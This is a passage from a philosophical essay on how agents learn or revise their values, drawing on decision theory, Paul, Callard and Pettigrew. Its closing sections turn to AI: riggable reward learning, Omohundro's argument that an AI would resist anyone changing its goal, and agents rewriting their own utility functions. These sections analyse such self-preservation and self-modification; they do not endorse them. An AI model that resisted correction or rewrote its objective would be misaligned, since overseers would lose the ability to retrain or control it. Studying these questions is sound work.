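Now suppose she expects her confidence in A to average 0.4 by September. If she has grounds for thinking that the evidence will favour B, she should already lower her confidence in June. If she has no such grounds but still expects her confidence to change, something other than evidence will be changing it. It may be a bias, as when she knows that a charming recruiter from the law school persuades everyone. Or it may be a real change in what she values. A woman of thirty can predict that she will care less about late nights at sixty, as most people do, without having any reason to think that she cares less about them now.

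Cyert and DeGroot thought adaptive utility could explain fads, because shoppers revise their beliefs about what they like. Houlding thinks fashions more likely reflect changes in people's actual utilities. The test for drift supports him when shoppers can foresee the change. For example, a man who buys this year's coat knowing he will be tired of it by next winter expects his taste to change, not to learn more about what it already is.

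The test has two limits. First, it covers only Ann's own expectations, so other people may foresee a drift that she can't. Her mother, who is certain that A is right, should expect Ann's confidence in it to rise to about 0.80 on average. Second, a process can pass the test without being learning. A drug that replaced Ann's utility function at random might leave the averages unchanged.

Drift matters more when an agent can choose its own evidence. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020) considers an agent that scores each possible future using the probabilities it will give the candidates at the end. This is harmless with an ordinary trial, which still gives Ann 8.2. But suppose there is also a camp that convinces everyone who attends that A is theirs, whatever the truth, and that attending lowers the score by one unit under either candidate. By the beliefs Ann would have afterwards,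 camp followed by music is worth 10 − 1 = 9, which beats the trial's 8.2. Yet it leaves her worse off under both candidates than going straight into music, since she gets 9 instead of 10 if A is hers and 1 instead of 2 if B is hers. The paper shows more generally that when the learning process is riggable, meaning that the agent can steer what it ends up believing, the agent may choose a course that is certain to be worse under every candidate function than another it could have taken. Ann avoids this mistake if she judges the camp by her beliefs in June, which put camp followed by music at 6.6.

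London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, study reflection under a no-drift condition, which requires an agent's present valuation of an option to equal the valuation it expects to have after reflecting on it. Suppose Ann divides a career in music into performing and teaching. She thinks one will turn out to be worth 9 and the other 6.2, an average of 7.6, but she can't yet say which is which. Reflection will let her choose the better one, so it is worth 1.4 even though she expects no change in the average. London and Mohseni prove that such reflection always has positive expected value if it uses no resources and the agent thinks the parts may differ in value. If it does use resources, and the expected gains shrink with each round, the agent should continue until the next round would use resources worth more than its expected gain.

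Their opening example is an arborist and a baker who both claim a rare orange. When they talk, they realise that the arborist mainly wants the seeds and the baker mainly wants the rind, so both can have what they want. It's debatable whether either has learned anything about their values, since the arborist presumably knew all along that she grew trees, but they gained a better list of options. The gain from reflection also depends on what would have happened without it. If Ann would have drifted from performing to teaching anyway once she found that she preferred it, thinking about it at eighteen saves her some time but is worth less than 1.4.

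### The problem of scale

The calculation so far has compared A's numbers with B's, and nothing yet entitles Ann to do that. A utility function has no natural unit, so multiplying all of B's numbers by ten leaves its preferences exactly as they were. Music now gets 20 under B and law gets 80. Music is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 20 = 13, and law is worth 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 80 = 26.8. Ann should therefore choose law in June, although neither her probabilities nor either candidate's preferences have changed. (The zero point does no harm. Adding 100 to B's numbers raises both careers by 30.)

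Boutilier (2003) calls this kind of average *expected* expected utility and notes that it depends on how one represents each function. *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a post based on work with the philosophers Toby Ord, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Will MacAskill, distinguishes a utility function from a utility class, which is the set of all functions that describe the same preferences. We can add two functions, but to add two classes we must first pick a function from each, and here that choice determines whether music or law ranks higher.

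Ann's behaviour won't reveal the right scale either. Suppose she uses the larger numbers for B but is 95.9% confident in A (70 chances in 73). Music then scores higher in June, by about 10.4 to 7.1, and law scores higher after a boring summer, by about 15.1 to 11.5. She makes the same choices as before, because only the product of a candidate's probability and its scale affects what she does. The same was true of the two Anns who disagreed about the mayor's chances of re-election.

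One proposed solution is to rescale every candidate so that its best option gets 1 and its worst gets 0. Under A, music gets 1 and law 0, and under B the reverse, so music wins by 0.7 to 0.3. Multiplying B's numbers by ten no longer changes the result. But the method makes Ann's choice depend on options she would never take. Suppose she could also train as an accountant, which gets −10 under A and 2 under B. A's range now runs from −10 to 10, so law gets 0.7 under A while music keeps its 1. B's range doesn't change. Music is still worth 0.7, but law is now worth 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.79. Adding an option that ranks last under A and joint last under B has changed Ann's choice from music to law.

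Another proposal is to equalise the variance of each candidate's numbers, which measures how widely they spread around their average. Variance depends on every option, not only the extremes, so one odd option usually matters less in a long list. In Ann's short list, including accountancy still puts law ahead. Variance also depends on how we count the options. If we list accountancy at two firms as two options, the variances change but the ranges don't.

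We could avoid dependence on the options by scaling each candidate over all possible outcomes. Another post, also entitled *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, explains why outcomes are an awkward choice for what candidate functions should apply to. Suppose one act leads to a single known outcome and another leads to a complicated lottery over many. A function over outcomes has to give each of them a number, though the decision depends only on the value of the known outcome and the average value of the lottery. If we scale by outcomes, a remote possibility, such as writing a symphony that people play for centuries, could widen A's range and so reduce the weight of everything else under A.

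A third approach is to put the candidate utility functions on a common scale. As Houlding explains it, Boutilier's solution assumes that every candidate has the same best outcome and the same worst one, and gives each of these outcomes the same utility under every candidate. Music and law can't be those outcomes, because the best career under A is the worst under B. Ann would have to bring in others, perhaps a long and happy life as the best and an early death as the worst. She would also have to assume that a long and happy life is exactly as good for her if B is hers as if A is, which is part of what she wanted to know.

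Houlding drops the requirement of a shared best and worst outcome, and scales combinations of an outcome and a state of mind. On Ann's original numbers, the best combination is a career in music with A as her function (10), and the worst is a career in music with B as her function (2). Law with B as her function gets 8, which is three quarters of the way from worst to best. Ann must therefore be indifferent between that combination and a gamble with a 75% chance of the best one and a 25% chance of the worst. She can never face this gamble, because she can't choose which function is hers. Houlding concedes that an agent who could answer all such questions would already know its preferences, which removes much of the reason for the theory.

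How serious the problem is depends on what a utility function is. On a psychological realist's view, there may be a fact about whether Ann would want law ten times as strongly if B were her utility function, even if she has no good way to discover it. Ann could then treat "B with large numbers" as another candidate with its own probability. A formalist can't do this, because she regards the large and small versions of B as the same function. An agent that wants to learn its values by Dewey's rule therefore needs either a fairly strong form of realism or a scale that it has simply chosen.

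### The same summer on the tool view

A tool theorist would say instead that Ann had a working function in June, which gave music 7.6 and law 5.2. By September she found music boring, and following that function would have meant years of it, so she built another. On this view, neither function was false. The 70% can't be the probability that A was really hers, because there was no fact about whether it was. She could treat it as the weight she gave A as one of two drafts, or as her forecast of how likely she was to be content in music.

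Some behaviour does distinguish value learning from value replacement. If Ann is learning, she will give up as much as 0.6 to have the trial before she commits. Suppose instead that 7.6 and 5.2 are simply how much she values music and law in June, and that the summer at the music school has a 38% chance of replacing her values with ones that favour law. By her June values, going is worth 0.62 × 7.6 + 0.38 × 5.2, or about 6.7, which is 0.9 less than enrolling for music at once. If she cares only about what she values in June, she should give up something to avoid the summer, or sign a binding contract with the conservatoire before it starts.

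Cooke (2017), in *Preference discovery and experimentation*, identifies which choices reveal that someone is uncertain about her tastes. Suppose Alice knows how much she likes the bus but has never used Uber, and she suspects the bus is better. If she takes the bus today, she doesn't mind committing to it for tomorrow. If she tries Uber today, she wants to keep both options open. Someone whose tastes changed at random would want both options open whatever she did today. Or suppose Alice takes the bus to work, not expecting to face the choice again, then learns that she will face it several more times and takes an Uber home. An observer who ignored learning would think she had reversed her preference within a day.

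Ordinary shoppers may also make some choices partly to learn what they value. Houlding reports a study by Erdem and Keane of detergent purchases in about 3,000 American households. A model in which shoppers try brands partly for the information fitted slightly better than one in which they consider only the next wash. But the shoppers may have been learning how well each brand removes stains, which is a fact about the detergent rather than about their values.

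The same ambiguity lets a tool theorist account for everything that Ann does. The table's four values for after the summer can serve as a single utility function, which assigns 4.9 to music after a boring summer, 6.5 to law after a boring summer, and so on. An Ann who has this function, and thinks boredom 38% likely, would give up as much as 0.6 for the trial and then choose exactly as the learner does. She has no candidates. She learns only whether the summer was boring, and she has always preferred law to music if it was. Cooke claims only that the agent is "viewed as if" he learns his utility. A tool theorist may still prefer to use the two candidates, because they also cover what Ann should do after a second summer, or a month in a law office, without a separate number for every possible history.

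The two views might lead to different choices if someone offered Ann a test that would identify her true utility function but not predict how either career would feel. She has a reason to pay up to 1.8 for the test on the discovery view, but no reason to pay anything on the tool view. Her decision would suggest how she regards her utility function, but it wouldn't show that she was right, and a determined formalist could still attribute the payment to an unusual taste for acting in accordance with test results.

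## Revisions that evidence alone does not settle

When Ann compared music with law, each of her candidate utility functions already assigned a number to both careers, and she assumed that her own function, whichever it was, would not change between June and September. Evidence can guide an agent's values only under conditions like these. If the agent replaces its theory of the world, its utility function may not assign a number to anything in the new theory. If its values change, evidence about the old ones may not help it decide what to do now.

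### When the new theory leaves out what one values

Suppose an engineer builds a machine to keep a room at a steady temperature, and defines temperature by the movement of atoms. The machine later replaces its classical physics with quantum physics, in which atoms aren't clearly defined objects and may not be among the basic objects at all. Its goal then no longer matches any state of the world as the machine now describes it. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) calls this an ontological crisis, where an ontology is an agent's model of what the world contains.

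The engineer could avoid the crisis by defining the goal over the machine's sensor readings, which keep their format whatever the machine believes. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because we want the machine to change the world, and the readings are only a proxy that the machine might learn to manipulate. He instead proposes carrying the old utility function over to the new model. His method works for finite-state models in which each action leads to a new state with some probability and each state produces an observation.

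1. Match each state of the new model with a state of the old one, or split it between several old states in fixed proportions.
2. Make a second map in the other direction.
3. Measure how well the maps preserve predictions. Take a state of the new model, translate it into the old model, predict the effect of an action there, translate the result back, and compare it with the new model's own prediction. Do the same starting from the old model, and check that matched states produce similar observations.
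4. Adjust both maps until the total error is as small as possible. (De Blanc measures error by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which shows how badly one probability distribution approximates another.)
5. Give each new state the average utility of the old states it matches, weighted by the proportions.

De Blanc tried this on an agent that wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor. The agent believes the corridor has four places, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns there are five places. The table shows the map that de Blanc's program found, with the values the map implies for his agent and for another agent whose goal is to stand at old place 3.

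| New place | Matching old place | Value if the goal was old place 4 | Value if the goal was old place 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about half each | 0 | about 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 | 1 | 0 |

De Blanc's agent should still stand at the right-hand end, as most people would expect. A defender of the discovery view can easily explain this by saying that the agent always wanted to be at the right-hand end and was wrong only about the corridor's length.

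The other agent's case is less clear. In the shorter corridor, place 3 was two steps from the left end and one step from the right, but no place in the longer corridor is both. The agent's utility function didn't specify which distance mattered, because no place in the shorter corridor had one without the other. The map links place 3 most strongly to the place next to the right-hand end, but it was chosen to preserve predictions, which has nothing to do with why the agent wanted to stand at place 3.

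Other features of the method are arbitrary too. It counts errors about movement and errors about observations equally. The program started from random maps and improved them in small steps, and its result depended on the starting map, so de Blanc reports the best of ten runs. He calls the method ad hoc and leaves it to others to handle continuous models and agents whose sensors change.

Preserving predictions can also lose what the agent cared about. A fisherman might want the spirit of his river to be content, and believe that a contented spirit brings clean water and full nets. If he then accepts a theory that includes rainfall, silt and fish stocks but no spirits, De Blanc's method would match the spirit's contentment with whatever brings clean water and full nets under the new theory. He would now value light rain and healthy stocks. But he may have loved the spirit for its own sake and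 regarded the fish as its thanks. He could reasonably decide to look after the river, keep up the old ceremonies for his neighbours' sake, or stop caring about any of it, and he can't find out which to do by studying the river.

### Values without complete worlds

Part of the difficulty comes from assuming that a utility function has to apply to complete descriptions of the universe. In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, Demski (2020) calls this assumption *reductive utility* and divides it into three claims: each possible world is a complete arrangement of basic physical stuff, such as particles; a rational agent's utility function gives every world a number; and a computer program could calculate that number, as accurately as we like, from a description of the world. Demski says he has met all three claims together only in conversation, but he thinks many people assume much of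 this view.

If an agent cares about beauty and its utility function applies to arrangements of particles, the function has to include a way to detect beauty in those arrangements. People enjoy sunsets without having any such detector. The agent would also have to rebuild the function whenever physicists changed their minds about what the world is made of.

Demski objects to the third claim with the example of an agent that gets a utility of 10 if it ever pushes a button and −10 if it never does. To calculate a world's utility, a program would have to check each day for a push. If the agent never pushed the button, the program would search forever, because however many days it had checked, a push could still come later. So this simple preference has no computable utility function.

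The agent can still make decisions if it estimates as it goes. Suppose it starts with a 50% chance of never pushing, 25% of pushing on the first day, 12.5% on the second, and so on. Its expected utility is 0. After one day without a push, the chance of never pushing rises to 0.5 ÷ 0.75, or two thirds, and expected utility falls to about −3.3. After two days it is −6. An agent that did these calculations would push immediately, without ever having to evaluate a whole world.

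To make room for such agents, Demski turns to a framework from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker. They attach both probabilities and values to propositions, such as "the river runs clean", without assuming that there are complete worlds underneath. Any proposition can have further detail added to it. The main rule governs two propositions, A and B, that can't both be true:

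value of (A or B) = (P(A) × value of A + P(B) × value of B) ÷ (P(A) + P(B))

Suppose the fisherman still believes in the spirit. He thinks there is a 39% chance that the river will run clean this year with a contented spirit in it, which he values at 10, and a 1% chance that it will run clean although there are no spirits, which he values at 2. If the river can run clean in no other way, he values "the river runs clean" at (0.39 × 10 + 0.01 × 2) ÷ 0.40 = 9.8.

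Once he is convinced there are no spirits, he values a clean river at only 2. His values haven't changed, because he already assigned 2 to a clean river without spirits. If he now assigned it 8 instead, the news alone couldn't explain the change. The framework therefore still distinguishes learning about the world from changing one's values, even though it has no separate utility function that stays the same while beliefs change.

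But suppose he had never thought about a clean river without spirits. He would have valued "the river runs clean" at 9.75 if a clean river without spirits were worth 0 to him, and at 10 if it were worth 10. Because these values are so close, he can infer almost nothing from his old opinion of clean rivers about what he should think now, and the averaging rule allows both 0 and 10.

A reviewer commenting on Demski's post makes a similar complaint in general terms. The reviewer agrees that changes of ontology are a real problem but thinks Jeffrey and Bolker only hint at a solution. A full solution would explain what language the propositions are in and how observations change their values, and would prove that the resulting agent behaves sensibly. Demski hopes to supply this with logical induction, a method for keeping one's estimates hard to exploit by betting, but the reviewer thinks Demski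 has not shown that this works. The reviewer also doubts that we need utility functions no program can compute, and points out that estimating as one goes may be just as impossible. For example, if the agent will push the button on the day a randomly chosen program halts, no program can calculate the chance that the agent ever pushes it.

The reviewer is right about translation, though the framework does show where the gap is. If the fisherman already had an attitude to clean rivers without spirits, he can find out what it is, as the discovery view says. If he had none, he has to extend his values to a case they never covered. Asking what he would want with full information, as a defender of ideal reflection might, may not settle the matter, because every fully informed version of him has stopped believing in the spirit, and these versions may have replaced it with different things. The tool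 view describes this case better, because he can choose an extension that fits the rest of what he cares about without pretending to have discovered it.

### Choosing what one can't yet judge

An agent's values may change even when every term in its utility function keeps its meaning. In the talk *The Transformative Experience*, Paul (2019) imagines that your friends have become vampires. They say that it's fabulous, they have new senses, and you should join them. When you ask for details, they reply that no human can understand what it's like. Paul asks whether anyone should make an irreversible choice based on such testimony.

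L. A. Paul calls an experience transformative if it teaches us something we could learn only by having it and also changes our central preferences or the way we live. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* gives parenthood as her standard example. A childless woman can't know what it will be like to love her own child, and if she has one, she may no longer care much about what she now fears losing.

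Paul argues that this rules out a common way of choosing, in which we imagine what each outcome would be like for us and ask how much we would value it. Ann can't accurately imagine being a vampire without having been one, so she can't judge how much she would value it or compare it with staying human. Paul suggests that Ann instead ask whether she wants to *discover* what being a vampire is like, whether or not she'd enjoy it.

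Her argument has attracted many objections. In a review of Paul's book *Transformative Experience*, Bykvist (2015) says that Ann needs to know only how much she would like being a vampire, not what it would be like. Tom Dougherty, Sophie Horowitz and Paulina Sliwa make a similar point. They imagine a box that delights everyone who looks inside, although nobody can describe the experience. It seems perfectly rational to look. If Ann isn't sure how much she would like being a vampire, she can spread her confidence over several possibilities, as she did with her candidate functions.

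Paul replies that relying on other people's reports can make a choice inauthentic. In her example, Sally has always expected a child to make her happy but decides against having one because research suggests that childless people are happier. Paul finds this bizarre. Bykvist doesn't see why, since Sally is using relevant evidence about how to get the happiness she wants. In *Arguing with the Vampire* (2019), the psychologist Paul Bloom also disagrees with her about how far such data should guide us.

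Choosing an experience in order to discover what it is like has its own problems. Bykvist says that he, like many normal people, doesn't care about such discoveries. Discovery is also an odd reason to create a child. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that this motive can't decide between two transformative options, since both offer a discovery.

The discovery view works fairly well when the difficulty is ignorance. Ann can treat the vampires' reports as evidence, although poor evidence, about how she'd respond. But Bykvist thinks that transformative choices are hard mainly because they change our deepest values, and better evidence doesn't remove that problem. Suppose Ann now thinks drinking blood is disgusting and wrong, but knows for certain that as a vampire she would love it and be glad she had changed. She knows everything relevant about both sets of values, but still has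 to decide which should count.

### Growing into a value

Agnes Callard thinks the vampire's bite is a misleading example because it makes the change seem to happen all at once. *Aspiration*, Thomason's review of Callard's book, explains her view that people usually become parents gradually. They imagine having children, spend time with other people's, and move towards the decision in fits and starts. Callard rejects the assumption, described in The Philosophers' Magazine's *Aspiration*, that a person first decides to be changed and the change then happens by itself.

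Callard calls the gradual process aspiration. Someone who aspires to appreciate wine can't yet taste what experts taste, so she can't act on a full understanding of its value. According to Callard, she acts on a *proleptic* reason, a provisional reason to pursue a good she only partly grasps. In *Proleptic Reasons*, Callard argues that sound reasoning can't derive such a reason from the person's existing desires, because learning to value something isn't a way of satisfying values one already has.

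This differs from the value learning that Ann did at music school. She treated her boredom as evidence that music wasn't what she wanted most, whereas an aspiring wine lover who finds a famous burgundy dull is more likely to conclude that she hasn't learned to taste it yet. Both reactions can be reasonable. But if the wine lover explains every dull glass this way, she could never find out that wine isn't worth the trouble, and she would be in much the same position as someone attending a camp that convinces everybody. She can guard against this by checking for progress that doesn't depend on enthusiasm, such as whether she can now tell two wines apart.

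A sceptic may say that the beginner needs no special kind of reason. She might be curious, or want to share a friend's hobby, and those are ordinary desires. *Eros, Interest, and Partiality*, a review of Callard's book, accepts that Callard has noticed something real but objects to her "bizarre side conditions" on what can count as a reason. Callard's aspirants seem to respect their pursuits intellectually without wanting to engage in them. Callard can reply that curiosity may explain the first few glasses but not why the beginner thinks her present taste is poor. That reply works for people who do think so, but others try wine and come to like it.

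The aspirant doesn't fit the discovery view exactly, because she is trying to learn about wine rather than about her present utility function, which may correctly assign wine a low number. The tool view fits her less well, because her function may work perfectly for her present choices, leaving her no practical reason to rebuild it. She wants to revise it because she thinks it omits something worth valuing, and she could be wrong about that. Her attitude is therefore closer to discovery, but whether she is right depends on the worth of wine, or on what she could come to love, rather than on what she already values.

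### Averaging over one's selves

Aspiration begins with dissatisfaction, but other people are content with their present values and foresee that those values will change. Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2018) describes Aneri, who can train as a police officer or work as a conservation officer. She values conformity slightly more than directing her own work. Police work would give her almost no freedom, which would frustrate her as she is now. But people tend to adopt the values of their jobs, and as a police officer she would probably come to value conformity so highly that the work would suit her very well.

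Some apparent changes of value need no new theory. Pettigrew prefers lemon sorbet on Mondays and dark chocolate ice cream on Fridays, so on Monday he should order chocolate for Friday. He values the pleasure of eating on both days, and only the food that gives him that pleasure changes. Pettigrew rejects treating Aneri in the same way, by adding up how well each moment of her life would satisfy the values she has at that moment, because this makes abandoning one's values too easy. Aneri would have to join the police whenever that gave her new self a little more satisfaction, no matter how different her new values were.

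He proposes that she treat her past, present and future selves as members of a group and take a weighted average of their utilities, with weights that add up to 1. She uses only her present beliefs, since they should already take account of what her earlier selves knew. The following numbers are invented but fit his description.

| | Utility to Aneri now | Utility to Aneri in the job |
|---|---|---|
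| Conservation officer | 6 | 6 |
| Police officer | 3 | 7 |

If her present self has weight *w*, the police job scores 3*w* + 7(1 − *w*), or 7 − 4*w*, and conservation scores 6 whatever the weights are. With equal weights, the police job scores 5, so she should choose conservation. She should join the police only if her present self gets less than a quarter of the weight.

The calculation assumes that a utility of 6 now means the same as a utility of 6 later. This is the problem of scale again, but here the utility functions belong to different selves rather than to rival hypotheses about one self. Pettigrew offers a method for matching the scales, but the Stanford Encyclopedia says it is an open question whether any such method succeeds.

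Pettigrew admits that a constructivist should say Aneri's present utilities already include how much she cares about her future values, which leaves nothing to average. But he is a realist. He holds that each self has "local" utilities, which represent what it values, and that the agent needs a further set for making decisions. His position therefore combines the two views of utility. Aneri can be wrong about her local utilities, and she can investigate what police officers come to want. She then builds the function she decides with from these local utilities, and no fact about any of her selves determines how much weight each one gets.

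Burri (2022), in *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves*, argues that this leaves the method with little to say. Fernando can bind himself now to give a tenth of his pension to charity. He wants to do so, but knows that once retired he would rather spend the money on portraits of himself and his pets. Rationality allows any weights that add up to 1, so it allows either choice. Pettigrew suggests further considerations for setting the weights reasonably, and one of them is that a self should count for more if it is psychologically closer to the present one. This favours charity. But Burri then imagines Fernanda, who wants the portraits now and will prefer charity when she retires. The same consideration tells her to bind herself to the portraits, although her later values seem morally better. We could add a rule that better values get more weight, and Burri thinks that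 Pettigrew's theory can accommodate one. But then most of the guidance comes from the added rules and very little from the averaging. (She doubts that any decision theory could do much better.)

Paul objects that Pettigrew treats a person's future selves like other people, when the difficulty was to understand how they could be *oneself*.

The result can also depend on how finely one describes the outcomes. Suppose a man is considering adopting a child who is as likely to be shy as outgoing. He now gives adoption a utility of 2 either way. In five years he will have grown fond of whichever temperament the child has, and will give it 6 and the other −2, though he still won't be able to tell which it is. If he describes the outcome simply as "adopting", his later self gives it 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × (−2) = 2, and weighting his present and later utilities equally gives a score of 2. If he separates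 "adopting a shy child" from "adopting an outgoing child", his later self gives 6 to whichever comes about, and the score is (2 + 6) ÷ 2 = 4. If remaining childless is worth 3 to both selves, he should stay childless on the coarse description but adopt on the fine one.

Pettigrew acknowledges this problem and gives a longer example about adoption. Not adopting scores 1, while adopting scores 2 on the coarse description and 0 on the fine one. The 0 is doubtful because he treats shy and outgoing as equally likely even where the man's later self is certain of one. If the probabilities match the later self's evidence, adopting scores 2 again. But his general argument doesn't depend on the example.

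His solution is to describe outcomes in enough detail to include everything any of one's selves will ever care about. This brings back something close to the complete worlds that Demski wanted to avoid. The fisherman couldn't have written such a description while he believed in the spirit, because he didn't yet have words for what he would later value.

On the whole, the tool view gives a better account of Aneri's choice. She can learn from evidence what each self values and how likely each change is, but not how much each self should count. She can decide without believing that one true utility function underlies them all.

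### Do former values keep a claim?

Pettigrew's averages can include past selves. Blandine spent years preparing to be a musician, and gave up time with her friends to practise and study. Two weeks ago she lost interest in music and became committed to physics. Now, on the same day, friends invite her to join a band and a university offers her a place to study physics. Many people would say that her old ambition should have no weight in her decision.

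If Blandine changed her mind because she learned something, she is probably right to disregard her former opinion. It was an estimate, and her new opinion already takes account of whatever evidence supported it. But if her values were simply replaced, her former self wasn't mistaken. Pettigrew thinks she is then permitted to give her former values some weight. He compares her with Roshni, whose grandmother made sacrifices for her and hoped that she would go to university. Roshni may reasonably consider those wishes even after her grandmother's death.

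Pettigrew further argues that we sometimes *must* give weight to the values of past selves, if we have justly benefited from certain kinds of sacrifice they made. Blandine's years of study helped to win her the university place. Robert Nozick's well-known objection to such principles is that nobody can throw a book into your house and then demand payment for it. Pettigrew replies that a benefit may create an obligation even if nobody may enforce it, and that we have other duties we never agreed to, such as helping a drowning child. But we should want to save the child anyway, as he notes, whereas Blandine has no independent reason to want to play in a band. It also matters that Roshni's grandmother died still holding her values, while Blandine gave hers up. Pettigrew answers that Blandine's earlier selves never gave up anything, because they ceased to exist with their values intact. This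 answer relies on treating a person as a series of selves, which Paul disputes.

Dementia makes the question harder, because other people have to answer it. Suppose a retired judge signs a directive refusing treatment for infections if she can no longer follow a conversation. Years later she can't, and she has pneumonia. She enjoys the garden and her visitors, though she doesn't know their names. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the law doesn't regard someone in her position as competent to change the directive, so others must decide whether to follow her earlier preferences or her present ones.

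Her family should first ask why she signed the advance directive. If she expected to be miserable, she was wrong about a matter of fact, and her own earlier values may now favour treatment. But she may have known that she could be content and still not have wanted her life to end with years of confusion. In that case, her present contentment isn't evidence against that wish. She also doesn't seem to have learned anything from her illness about what she valued, since it has damaged the abilities she would need to learn it.

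One could average her earlier and present utilities, as Pettigrew suggests, but he leaves the weights open, and the family disagree about them. One could also take the transformation literally. Parfit imagined a young Russian socialist who expects to inherit a fortune and lose his ideals, and who tells his wife to think of him as no longer existing if he loses them. If the judge has likewise become a different person, then according to the Stanford Encyclopedia, holding her to the directive is like binding her to someone else's preferences. Pettigrew's principle about sacrifices would still apply between two people, and the earlier judge may have saved the money that now pays for the care. But even a generous gift doesn't normally oblige its recipient to forgo treatment for pneumonia.

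The tool view has trouble explaining why the family should consult the directive. The judge no longer uses the utility function expressed in the directive, and if a function matters only when it is used, this one gives no one a reason to follow it. The discovery view does a little better, because there is a fact about what she valued for most of her life, and the directive is good evidence of it. But to show that her former values have authority over her now that she is ill, her family also need a moral argument about what people owe to someone's past wishes and to her present happiness.

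## Why a self-modifying agent would keep its utility function

Aneri can change her values only by taking a job and waiting for it to change her, but a computer program that can edit its own code could replace its utility function in one step. An agent is *reflectively stable* if it would choose to keep its present values and way of deciding even when it could inspect and rewrite itself. Several writers on artificial intelligence have argued that most agents would refuse to swap a hard goal, such as winning at chess, for one they would achieve whatever they did, and some have tried to prove it.

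### Judging the new goal by the old one

Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that advanced AI systems will have certain tendencies unless their designers counteract them. In a talk on the same paper, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he explains why one of these is a tendency to preserve the utility function. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An agent picks the action that it expects to do most for its present goal.
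2. Changing its goal is one of the actions open to it.
3. If it changes its goal, its future self will work for the new goal and will usually do less for the present one.
4. So changing the goal will usually look like a bad action to the agent as it is now.
5. It therefore leaves its goal alone, and resists anyone else who tries to change it.

Suppose an arsonist offers a book-loving agent the goal of burning books. The future agent would be happy burning them, but the agent making the decision still loves books and can foresee that it would burn them. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) makes the same point about an artificial general intelligence (AGI) that produces paperclips and considers switching to thumbtacks. Since it hasn't switched yet, it compares the two goals by how many paperclips each would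 lead to. An agent may also resist adding a goal. In *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), a chess robot objects to a change that would make it play checkers too, because it would then play less chess.

The argument assumes that the agent has a definite goal to protect. Omohundro notes that designers may bury a system's goals in a complicated algorithm, and he expects the system to work out what they are before it rewrites anything. The discovery view may describe only part of this work. If the chess robot already has some interest in checkers, a clear statement of its goals has to include how many games of checkers are worth one game of chess. The old code may never have settled that figure, in which case the robot would have to pick one, as Ann picked a price for her evenings, and would have no earlier figure to preserve.

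### When the old goal favours a new one

Omohundro allows three exceptions. An agent might want the function stored inside it to have the value zero for as long as possible, and the way to achieve that is to overwrite the function. It might delete part of a very large function to save memory, if it never expects to need that part. Or it might add a desire for revenge and let others see that it has done so, to deter them from attacking. (He credits this third case to Carl Shulman.)

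Miller and colleagues extend the case of revenge to promises. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a paperclip maker would gain 10 paperclips if Alice cooperated, and promises her a reward that would use up 3. Once she had cooperated, it would do better to break its promise. Alice foresees this and doesn't cooperate, so it gains nothing. But if it gives itself a strong aversion to breaking promises, and Alice can see that it has, she cooperates, it gives her the reward, and it gains 7 paperclips overall. Adding a second goal therefore serves its original one. A good reputation could have the same effect, although Miller and colleagues point out that people have less reason to trust the reputation of an agent that can rewrite itself.

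Agents in trouble may also accept changes to their goals. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* mentions a very poor system that takes payment to promote a marketer's products, and defeated military systems that would rather give up some of their goals than be destroyed. Miller and colleagues suggest that in a fiercely competitive environment, agents might trade away nearly all their original goals and end up with almost identical utility functions. Intelligence would then affect which goals an agent had, contrary to the "orthogonality thesis" in their title, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. They illustrate this with a story about a paperclip maximiser rather than a model, so it is hard to say how far such trading would go. They accept that an agent much more powerful than its neighbours would have no reason to make such trades.

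### From the Gödel machine to a theorem

Jürgen Schmidhuber built a similar principle into a design called the Gödel machine. The machine may rewrite any part of its own program, but only after proving that the rewrite will increase its expected utility. Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, reports Schmidhuber's conclusion that the machine could therefore replace its utility function only after proving that the new one was useful according to the present one.

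Hibbard then gives a proof of his own. At each step his agent chooses an action and also the policy it will follow next. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every possible history. He assumes that the agent changes its policy only for a strict improvement, that it discounts the future at a constant rate, and that nothing in its environment can read or alter its program. If the agent switched to a new policy, there would have to be some observation after which the new policy did better than the old one. But the old policy already picks the best available action and successor after every observation, so no such observation exists, and the agent never switches.

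Without the rule that the agent switches utility functions only for a strict improvement, it could switch whenever it expected a tie. Everitt and colleagues point out that Hibbard's result shows only that at least one best policy does not modify itself. They add that such a policy exists even for an agent that doesn't foresee how a rewrite would affect it.

### Three ways to value a rewrite

In Everitt and colleagues' model, each action also selects the agent's next utility function, and the agent can choose any function at any step. A real machine would have less freedom, but if an agent with this much freedom behaves safely, one with less should too. Each function gives every step a score between 0 and 1, and a discount factor, γ, makes later steps count for less. Everitt and colleagues also assume that the agent's observations don't depend on which function it has selected, and that no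 function raises or lowers a score for rewriting itself.

They compare three kinds of agent, which value an action in different ways:

hedonistic value = expected (next step's score by the new function + γ × hedonistic value of continuing with the present policy)

ignorant value = expected (next step's score by the present function + γ × ignorant value of continuing with the present policy)

realistic value = expected (next step's score by the present function + γ × realistic value of continuing with the new policy)

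A hedonistic agent wants its future self to score each moment highly, using whatever utility function it has at the time. An ignorant agent scores the future by its present utility function but assumes it will keep choosing as it does now. A realistic agent also uses its present function but expects its future self to act on whatever function it has by then.

Everitt and colleagues describe a program that plays chess by typing its moves. A software bug lets it type a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.9 and honest play scores 0.5 a step. After the rewrite, all moves score the same under the new function, and suppose the program's play would then earn only 0.1 a step by the original one. Counting from the next step, the discount weights 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on add up to 10, so by the original function honest play is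 worth 5 and play after the rewrite is worth 1.

| Agent | Value of keeping the function | Value of rewriting it | Choice |
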